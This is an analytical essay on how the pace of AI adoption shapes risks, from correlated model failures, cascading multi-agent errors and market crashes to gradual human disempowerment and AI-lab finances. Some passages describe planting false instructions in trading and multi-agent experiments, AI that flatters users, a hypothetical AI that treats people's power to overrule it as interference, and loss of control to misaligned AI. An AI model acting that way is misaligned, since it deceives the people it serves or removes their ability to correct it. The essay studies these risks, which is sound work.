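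People who learn the same things also make the same mistakes. In a 1980s experiment, Knight and Leveson had programmers write the same program independently and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this experiment and a newer study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which programs written by twelve AI models also failed the same tests. Taking a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

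Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each firm using AI to rank the same applicants and interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. Some applicants are unsuitable for the job, though, and 20 sensible human recruiters would presumably turn many of them down too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a single shared algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and conclude that sharing one is less of a problem than critics suppose.

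Shared behaviour can even be useful. Ross and colleagues built a simulated market in which AI models traded a single asset. When the models had accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI did more of the trading. The researchers then gave every model commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high and instructing it to trade on the lower value. With AI doing all the trading, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The result partly measures instruction-following, and real traders don't all read the same news. Still, the experiment shows how a market could look safer for years as AI spread through it, then become much less accurate when one false story reached every trader.

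A wrong answer on a test also doesn't show that a model would fail badly enough to stop a business. Firms give the same model different data and jobs, so many of its errors should occur at different times. This protection is weakest when a developer changes the model for everyone at once, as CrowdStrike did with its software. Releasing updates to a few customers first would limit the damage at very little cost.

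### Errors that pass from one system to another

Two stock market accidents show that the amount of adoption an accident requires can differ even within one industry. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital started using new software on seven of its eight servers. Somebody had forgotten to update the eighth, where an obsolete program started running again and kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made about four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue within days, and a competitor agreed to buy it before the end of the year.

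The Knight Capital accident required only one firm to use the faulty software. Some share prices jumped, but Knight bore most of the loss, and the rest of the market kept working.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 needed much wider automation. American regulators traced it to one investment company's program, which was selling $4.1 billion of stock market futures. The program was set to make up 9% of trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them with one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Later studies disputed how much the original seller was to blame.

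The exchange's safeguard then paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Shares regained most of their losses within about half an hour. High-frequency firms were doing roughly half of all American share trading at the time, so automation was very widespread by volume, even though a fairly small number of firms did most of it.

AI agents could produce similar chains in ordinary office work, with one agent's mistake becoming another's starting point. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls these cascading reliability failures. Agents that share a model are worse at catching each other's errors because they have the same blind spots. Agents also often lose track of the group's overall goal, so nobody checks the final result against it.

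*From Spark to Fire*, a 2026 experiment, planted a false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a group and counted how many others adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the error spread from one to the next. When one agent receives messages from several others, repetition makes it more likely to adopt the error. If each source had an independent 20% chance of convincing an agent, five sources would have a 67% chance. Planting the error in an agent's instructions probably made that agent unusually resistant to correction, so the experiment is better evidence of how errors spread than of how often they start.

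Whether a chain of errors stops on its own depends on how many new errors each one causes. If each error causes 0.5 more on average, a single error leads to an average total of two, including the first. At 0.9, the total is ten. At 1 or more, the chain can continue until it runs out of agents or somebody intervenes. A small increase in how closely firms connect their agents could therefore make a large difference, and an economy could have years of minor incidents before the average reached 1.

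### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained why such chains are hard to prevent in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident in which several small faults combine. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and may not be able to see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from how the system works, though he thought they might be rare.

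At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They reduced the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water. Each fault was manageable on its own, but the operators couldn't see how the faults were combining until it was too late.

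Adding safety devices may not prevent these accidents, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. The training simulation that caused the 1979 false nuclear alarm was meant to make the warning system more reliable. Loosening the coupling between parts, for example by adding delays, works better. A five-second trading pause was enough to stop the fall in prices during the 2010 flash crash. AI agents tend to tighten the coupling, because firms use them partly to remove the delays of waiting for a person.

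Perrow's critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but have good safety records, thanks to constant training and staff who report mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more close calls than the critics would have predicted. But none of them led to a nuclear explosion, so the record supports Perrow more clearly on near misses than on disasters. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute because he doesn't say how often accidents should happen.

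### Do regulation and liability keep unsafe AI out?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies sometimes race to cut corners on safety, as happened with steamboats, mines and meatpacking. They argue that those races ended once regulation made companies bear the costs of their own accidents. Their main modern example is driverless cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies they compare, became the leader. Cruise lost its California licence after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner later shut down the robotaxi business. Uber sold its self-driving unit after the fatal crash described earlier.

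Regulation and liability should counteract the competitive pressure behind that crash. Uber faced consequences for giving in to that pressure, but only after someone had died. The filter Narayanan and Kapoor describe works mainly by letting small accidents happen, then finding and punishing whoever was responsible.

It still seems to be working in 2026. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because of the construction-closure incident, in which one car also tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo claimed that no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune. The regulator therefore acted against the safest company in the industry before anyone was hurt, and the cars kept running on city streets. Several cars also made much the same mistake, as expected when they share software.

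By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. That is strong evidence about ordinary crashes. But American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. We can learn even less from experience about failures that might happen once in decades.

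Liability also does less to discourage shared failures. A hospital that picks the most popular model pays for its own losses if the model fails, but not for the extra danger created when every other hospital picks it too. Its managers may even prefer a failure that other hospitals share, since nobody will single them out. Testing a model before release would not reveal the problem either, because the problem depends on how many users the model has. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes both shared flaws and cascading failures as effects of wide use that cannot be predicted from one model.

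Financial regulators responded to the flash crash by adding circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share whose price moves too quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly cite this as a success. It was relatively easy because exchanges already had the power to stop trading. There is no equivalent way to halt dealings among thousands of companies whose agents interact directly.

Armed forces are the furthest from meeting the conditions the filter needs. Their systems are secret, nobody can sue them for a false alarm, a nuclear warning system has no real attacks to learn from, and their competitors are enemies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, as saying that the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Each side could sincerely hold that position and still adopt the weapons out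 of fear that the other was about to. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, so it doesn't cover the critical user whose mistake could do the most harm.

### Which accidents could be catastrophic, and would slow adoption delay them?

A nuclear war started by a false alarm would clearly be catastrophic. A 2022 study led by Rutgers University estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That number depends on disputed assumptions about how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, but the explosions alone could kill many millions. It is unclear whether AI would make such a war more likely, because a better warning system could prevent false alarms but also lead people to trust the ones that remain.

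Slow adoption of AI by nuclear commands, of which there are at most nine, would delay this accident, but slow adoption across the economy would not. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) predicts that militaries will absorb AI slowly enough that agreements made now could still influence how they use it. It also notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so the governments that would have to make these agreements are currently making few.

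Shared and cascading failures have so far been much less than catastrophic. The CrowdStrike outage cost billions of dollars, but most organisations were working again within days. The flash crash erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, but most of it was recovered the same afternoon. To kill millions of people, a failure would probably have to keep essential services down for weeks, as would a cyberattack. Those services would also have to depend on a few models and be unable to work without them.

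Very few have reached that point, so slower adoption would delay these accidents more than it would delay most threats that begin with a laboratory or an attacker. How much it would delay them depends on who adopts AI. A country where most shops avoided AI would show low adoption in surveys, but it could still lose its electricity in an afternoon if every power company used the same model to balance its grid and that model failed.

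## How much adoption does gradual disempowerment need?

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system worked as its owners intended. People would lose influence because the economy, culture and the state no longer needed them.

The best-known version of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the observation that large social systems serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence the systems without trying, because an economy needs workers and a government needs people to pay taxes and carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

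If AI did the work instead, the second kind of influence would disappear and the first would weaken, since a strike achieves little against an employer who does not need the strikers. Losses in one system would spread to the others. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which would make it harder for voters to protect the remaining jobs. Eventually people might be unable to direct resources or influence decisions at all.

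The milder outcome is relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 95% of all spending and AI systems direct 5%, and that spending by people grows 3% a year while spending by AI systems grows 30%. After about 25 years the two shares have swapped, although people are spending twice as much as before. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

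Relying on AI is not enough to produce either outcome. People often delegate decisions without losing power, because they can change the rules or take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it.

### Work and income

The economic part of the argument requires AI to replace workers on a large scale, not just help them. American workers use AI in about 5% of their work hours, but their employers still need them and pay them for those hours.

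Wages might fall before AI can do every job. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before that point. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

Something similar happened to horses. As railways spread, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew from about 4 million in 1840 to more than 20 million in 1900, because goods still had to be hauled to and from the stations. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over that work too, and the population fell from a peak of about 26 million around the First World War to roughly 3 million by 1960.

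The comparison with horses shows that a technology can raise demand for a kind of labour for decades before destroying that demand. It is a poor guide to what would happen to people afterwards. Horses could not vote, own shares or retrain, and their numbers fell mainly because their owners stopped breeding them.

Workers' leverage also depends on which jobs AI takes. If AI replaced most office workers but people still drove the lorries and ran the power stations, a few hundred thousand strikers could bring a country to a halt. If it replaced the lorry drivers and power station staff first, workers could lose much of their leverage while unemployment was still low.

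People might also move into jobs where customers want a human, such as care, teaching and the arts. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* considers this possibility, drawing on the economist Alex Imas, who expects income to shift to such work as machines make ordinary goods cheaper. That would keep people employed, and nurses and teachers would still have some bargaining power. But potters and yoga instructors would have little, because a government could withstand a very long strike by them.

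The economic indicators are mostly far from what the argument requires. Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of American GDP has been around 60% for over a century. A narrower measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers most private business, was about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But much of that decline happened in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT. In early 2026, nearly all the firms in the Census Bureau's survey said AI had not changed how many people they employed.

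What people choose to study is a better early sign. Kulveit and colleagues predict "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop acquiring skills that they expect AI to make worthless, which makes AI more necessary. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12%, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). A weak job market for new programmers could explain the fall, whether or not AI weakened that market, and students also turned away from computing after the dot-com crash of 2000.

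### Culture and companionship

Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so a sect that forbade its members to eat would not last long. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence on people has put a rough limit on how bad a culture can get, and that the limit disappears if AI can create and spread ideas.

One example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern had spread partly because it was easy for AI systems to reproduce.

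For people to lose their influence over culture, AI would have to make or select most of what they read, watch and hear. In the extreme version, AI systems would also be much of the audience, so what people liked would stop mattering. Individuals can listen to AI songs or talk to an AI friend without approval from an employer or regulator, so culture could change well before the economy does.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the entry point for the whole process, because people's values shape how they vote and what they regulate. It claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence for this is mixed. When Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election, they found no significant effect on polarisation.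 The experiment could not measure how years of algorithmic feeds affect a whole society, but it gives some reason to doubt that algorithms easily control opinion.

In music, AI's share of supply is far larger than its share of demand. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). These tracks get only 1 to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. If that fraud rate still held, AI tracks would account for less than half a percent of all streams by real listeners. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so their share might be very different on a platform that promoted them.

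AI companionship is much more common. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to seek an AI friend. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them AI seems to be an addition to human company.

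Advice may matter more than friendship, because someone who follows it lets AI influence a decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though the rate was higher when users discussed relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects, so companies that train models to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse.

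### What the state needs people for

A government depends on people for money, force and administration. It needs wide adoption of AI to stop depending on their money, because it cannot fund itself with taxes on AI businesses until those businesses produce much of the country's income. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes still supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. A government needs deep adoption only within the state to replace soldiers and officials with AI.

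#### Oil and democracy

Countries that rely on oil revenue are the usual evidence for what happens when a government does not need its taxpayers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the "resource curse", the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to have less democracy, development and freedom.

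Political scientists disagree about whether oil does this. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods instead of comparing oil states with other states. They found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. Andersen and Ross reply that oil began to have this effect only around 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries, so those countries' governments could not fund themselves with it. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

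The AI argument depends on democracies decaying, and evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive longer doesn't show that. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. If AI revenue worked like oil, it might do the most damage in countries where citizens already had little power.

Oil states also show that people can be disempowered without being poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about the two Gulf monarchies, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have very little say in who governs them. They are a better example of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

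#### Soldiers and the vote

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 paper and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". One thing they needed people for was mass armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made very large armies possible in the 19th century. In the late 20th century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful.

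Rulers who needed millions of soldiers may have offered them the vote in exchange for fighting, or because they feared what armed and organised men would do without it. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues found that conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime.

Since then, many democracies have stopped needing mass armies but have kept the vote. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, but the voting age stayed at 18. Rights can therefore outlast the reason for granting them, at least for half a century.

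But those governments still needed people as workers, taxpayers and police officers. AI might remove all of these needs at once, and there is no historical precedent for that.

#### Officials

Governments already use AI, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, but there is much less evidence that they no longer need officials. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, a mostly symbolic appointment that left him responsible for the system under the presidential decree. Human officials who approve AI recommendations without scrutiny would matter more and be harder to spot.

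### How losses could spread

Society could guard against gradual disempowerment by using one system, such as government, to correct another, such as the economy. If people lost their wages to AI, for example, voters could make the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the problem instead of solving it, because citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it for food and rent just as it was losing its reasons to listen to them. Duvenaud adds that citizens might also turn on one another. If the total budget for such payments were fixed, every group that argued successfully for more would leave less for everyone else.

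In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that almost every feedback in this account makes things worse. He finds it implausible that people would watch their jobs and influence disappear without organising. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly educated, which may make them better at organising.

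He is right that there is little about resistance in the original account, although it does mention that AI surveillance and policing could suppress protest. But his examples are not very encouraging. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the British government used thousands of troops against them. The writers won because studios still needed people to write scripts. A strike in 2040 might not have that advantage, so resistance seems most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting.

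### Could owners and voters keep control?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, thinks the economic argument fails as stated. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition may push owners to let AI run their businesses unsupervised, but it gives them no reason to let the AI keep the profits. Davidson expects economic power to end up with a few people, which he considers a serious danger, but a different one from everybody being disempowered.

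One reply is that ownership can become a formality. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king cannot spend the money it collects. Duvenaud makes the same point about monarchs in general, and adds that English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

Both examples are weaker than they sound. English kings lost power visibly. Parliament's supporters beheaded one in 1649, and an invasion drove out another in 1688. Many aristocrats made fortunes from coal and city land, and a marquess was still prime minister in 1902. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent income.

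A better reply is that property is safe only while the state reliably enforces it. People whose labour was worth nothing could not go back to work if they lost their savings, as people can today. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that legal rights would protect people from AI only while AI systems gained more from continuing to trade than from breaking the deal. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, doubts that people who had become unemployable would keep winning at investment, politics and persuasion.

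Both arguments rely on AI having aims that conflict with people's. This partly supports Davidson's broader claim that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need either misaligned AI or a small human elite. He guesses that all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misalignment or extreme concentration of power.

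Davidson argues that if AI were well aligned, everyone could have a truthful assistant to represent their interests and warn them when they were losing influence. Leaders would have such assistants too, and only a few dozen people run the most important countries and AI companies, so they should be able to agree on limits.

This assumes people would want the warnings. Davidson describes a world in which most people choose AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, and the user ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest this is realistic. It also matters whom an aligned AI obeys. A tax agency's AI would presumably obey the agency, and it could do so faithfully while the agency became less answerable to voters.

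Leaders may not agree to act, since each may prefer to be powerful for the next few decades and leave the long-term problem to somebody else. When 57 participants at a workshop on AI and democracy voted on 33 statements, the most widely accepted was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail when faced with real political incentives, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. But the participants were judging the tools of 2026, and the truthful superintelligent advisers Davidson has in mind would be far better.

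Wider ownership would address Davidson's worry about a small elite. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reviews several proposals, including "universal basic capital", which would give every citizen a stake in companies, and public funds that invest on everyone's behalf. These would be much easier to set up while most voters still have jobs and the bargaining power jobs give them.

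The two sides are closer than they appear. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80%, but he does not expect gradual disempowerment to run to completion. He thinks the most likely future is that society is partly disempowered and then loses control of a misaligned AI. In that case, gradual disempowerment would mainly leave people less able to resist a takeover.

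### Does every country have to adopt AI?

If a country refused to replace its workers and officials with AI, its citizens would keep their leverage over their own government but might lose influence over the rest of the world. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people had the least power.

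The United States and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output. If both economies ran almost entirely on AI and grew much faster than everyone else's, other countries might have to accept their terms on trade and security. Gradual disempowerment therefore seems to need very deep adoption in the leading economies, but not in most others.

Jedlička expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and may absorb job losses better, while the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. These differences could let people in one country learn from another's mistakes. They would help less if the cautious countries fell so far behind that they had to copy the others.

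Within a country, fewer organisations might be enough. Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote the coup report, described a scenario to Zershaaneh Qureshi in which a few companies and governments gain AI workforces equivalent to millions of people and outcompete everybody else. Elections continue, but biased AI systems help choose the candidates. The candidates compete over how much money to give people without jobs, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Only a few organisations need to control the AI in this scenario, but it still has to do most of the country's work, because otherwise citizens could threaten to stop working.

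*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI whose goal was human welfare could bring about the same result without any competition, because people's power to overrule it would interfere with any goal it had. That AI would need only one operator, but it would need far more authority than running one hospital would give it to make people's decisions irrelevant.

Human votes could also lose their value even if elections continue. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons, do nearly all the work and eventually outnumber human voters. Governments would have to give robots the vote, which none has done. This seems an unlikely first step toward disempowerment, because politicians who still depended on human voters would have to propose it.

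### Would slow diffusion prevent it?

Slow diffusion would delay gradual disempowerment more than almost any other threat, because disempowerment happens through people handing work and decisions to AI. On the trends described earlier, workers will not be using AI in half of all work hours until about 2036 at the earliest, and replacing those workers is a much bigger step. Slow diffusion would prevent disempowerment only if adoption stopped while people were still needed, or if people used the extra time to secure their income and influence in some other way.

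Davidson sees the slowness of gradual disempowerment as a reason to worry less about it. A coup or a takeover might be over before anybody could respond, but people could study gradual disempowerment as it happened and get help from better AI than exists today. That is a good argument for working on the faster threats first, but a weaker one for waiting, since it assumes people will recognise the problem while they can still do something about it.

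A slower change is harder to recognise. If labour's share of national income fell from 60% to 30% in ten years, it would drop by three percentage points a year, and politicians would be talking about it. Over sixty years, the drop would be half a point a year, which is small enough to miss among ordinary fluctuations. Economists could spend decades arguing about whether AI was responsible.

Slow replacement also gives people less reason to protest. A company that stops hiring and waits for its staff to retire may make fewer enemies and get less news coverage than one that dismisses 10,000 people. By the time the last employee retires, nobody may know how to do the job without AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that governments would keep responding to visible crises, such as the collapse of an industry, while the slower loss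 of human influence continued.

Living standards might not give a warning either. Duvenaud expects goods and services to become much cheaper at first, and thinks people could live very well for a long time after losing influence. The dangerous stage would come later, when AI-run businesses had grown enough to compete with people for land or electricity.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring influence directly by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much of the most popular culture people still create. Most existing surveys measure whether people use AI, which reveals very little about whether people are still needed.

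## Can slow adoption delay a threat indirectly, or make it worse?

Slow adoption could delay even a threat that needs no users, if AI companies depend on customers' money or data to build dangerous models. It could also make some threats worse, because a society that hardly uses AI may be poorly prepared for people who use it to do harm.

### Would weak sales slow the laboratories down?

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times its revenue a year earlier, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought on short-term contracts.

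Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than its income. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in $68 billion in that time, slightly less than the amount due. Many customers can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), while Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud computing however little they use.

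A long slump in demand would therefore probably slow AI research, but perhaps not soon enough to matter. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these would cover its operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for about three years with no paying customers. Those expenses rose 65% in one quarter, so the money could run out much sooner. But it could still last through 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's researchers.

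Investors are also betting on adoption. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion made sense only if its revenue reached $345 to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the current rate. If it became clear that businesses wouldn't buy that much AI, investors would probably stop paying long before 2030. But they judge adoption against their own expectations, so it could be slow by historical standards and still fund a great deal of research.

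Weak demand could speed up research in the short run, because the chips that serve customers can also run experiments. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a lower total but also puts the customers' share at less than a third.

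If every customer left and the company gave researchers the spare capacity, research computing would grow by about a quarter. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a model in which quadrupling research computing doubles the speed of research. In that model, the extra computing would make research about 12% faster. Losing every customer would soon cause the company more serious problems, but a modest slump could leave it with idle chips and a strong reason to look for a breakthrough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, already reads the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI.

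Other sources of money depend even less on AI sales. Google can fund research with advertising revenue, and a government could fund it with taxes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), so they would have several reasons to support it through a slump.

### Does strong AI need to learn from real use?

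Slow adoption would also limit AI's capabilities if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the most powerful AI will have to learn from real-world use, as self-driving cars did. In their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team in Asterisk, they treat strong AGI as a property of both a system and its environment. On that view, slow adoption delays every threat that needs strong AGI, including those that begin inside a company.

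Recent progress in mathematics and programming is evidence that AI models can improve without being widely used. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a language model on problems whose answers a computer could check. The model's success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% without any feedback from users. The model was first trained on a vast amount of human writing, which the company also did not need customers to get.

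Companies can also supply real-world use themselves, since every failure by an agent that helps with their research gives them something to fix.

The argument is stronger for tasks that go wrong in unusual ways. Both camps in the Asterisk statement thought that, even at the end of 2029, AI might not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Rare errors could remain even if average performance were excellent. A simulated airline website includes only the problems its programmers thought of, so developers probably need real websites to find the others.

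But they may not need many users. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 270 million miles by June 2026, less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. That was enough to learn a lot about ordinary crashes, even though hardly anyone had replaced their car with a Waymo. AI research needs such feedback less than medicine or management does. A lack of it could therefore slow an AI's attempt to take over the outside world but do little to stop a company from losing control of the AI.

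### Why defenders may fall behind

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting the flaw, apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. On May 12, a program called WannaCry used the tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding a ransom. The attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England.

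The fix had been available for 59 days. By June 27, when NotPetya used the same flaw, it had been available for 105 days, and many organisations still hadn't installed it. NotPetya could also steal passwords, so it reached some computers that had the fix. The attackers needed only one working program, while the defenders had to update machines in thousands of organisations, some of which worried that an update would break old equipment.

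Neither attack used AI, but AI could make the delay more dangerous. Suppose attackers take 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a hospital takes 60 days to install the fix. The hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI lets attackers exploit the flaw in two days, the hospital is exposed for 58. If the hospital also uses AI to test and install the fix in ten days, it is exposed for only eight. Slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't slow the attackers, so in this example it would put patients at risk for 50 more days.

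Faster patching can also be dangerous. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers because their owners had let it install automatically. Hospitals are right to test software before installing it, and AI would help them most by speeding up the testing rather than replacing it.

### Adaptation buffers

Between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. Helen Toner of Georgetown University calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

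The buffer ends because any fixed level of capability quickly gets cheaper, even as the most advanced models get more expensive. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

Toner therefore doubts that governments could keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controlling real nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that these controls were enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. AI at a given level of capability has no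 bottleneck that lasts as long.

Companies can lengthen a buffer by waiting longer before they publish a model's weights. Researchers can make it start earlier by forecasting a dangerous capability, for example by testing whether models help novices with laboratory work. The extra time helps only if people use it to build defences. If a buffer lasts B months, defences take D months to build, and work on them starts S months into the buffer, they are ready in time only if S + D ≤ B. With a 24-month buffer and an 18-month project, work can start up to six months in. If it starts after a year, attackers have the capability for six months before the defences are ready.

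Slow adoption by ordinary firms barely lengthens B, because attackers don't need those firms. It may well lengthen D if the defences require thousands of firms to install new tools. It may also lengthen S, because managers who have seen only an old chatbot may not believe a warning about the latest models.

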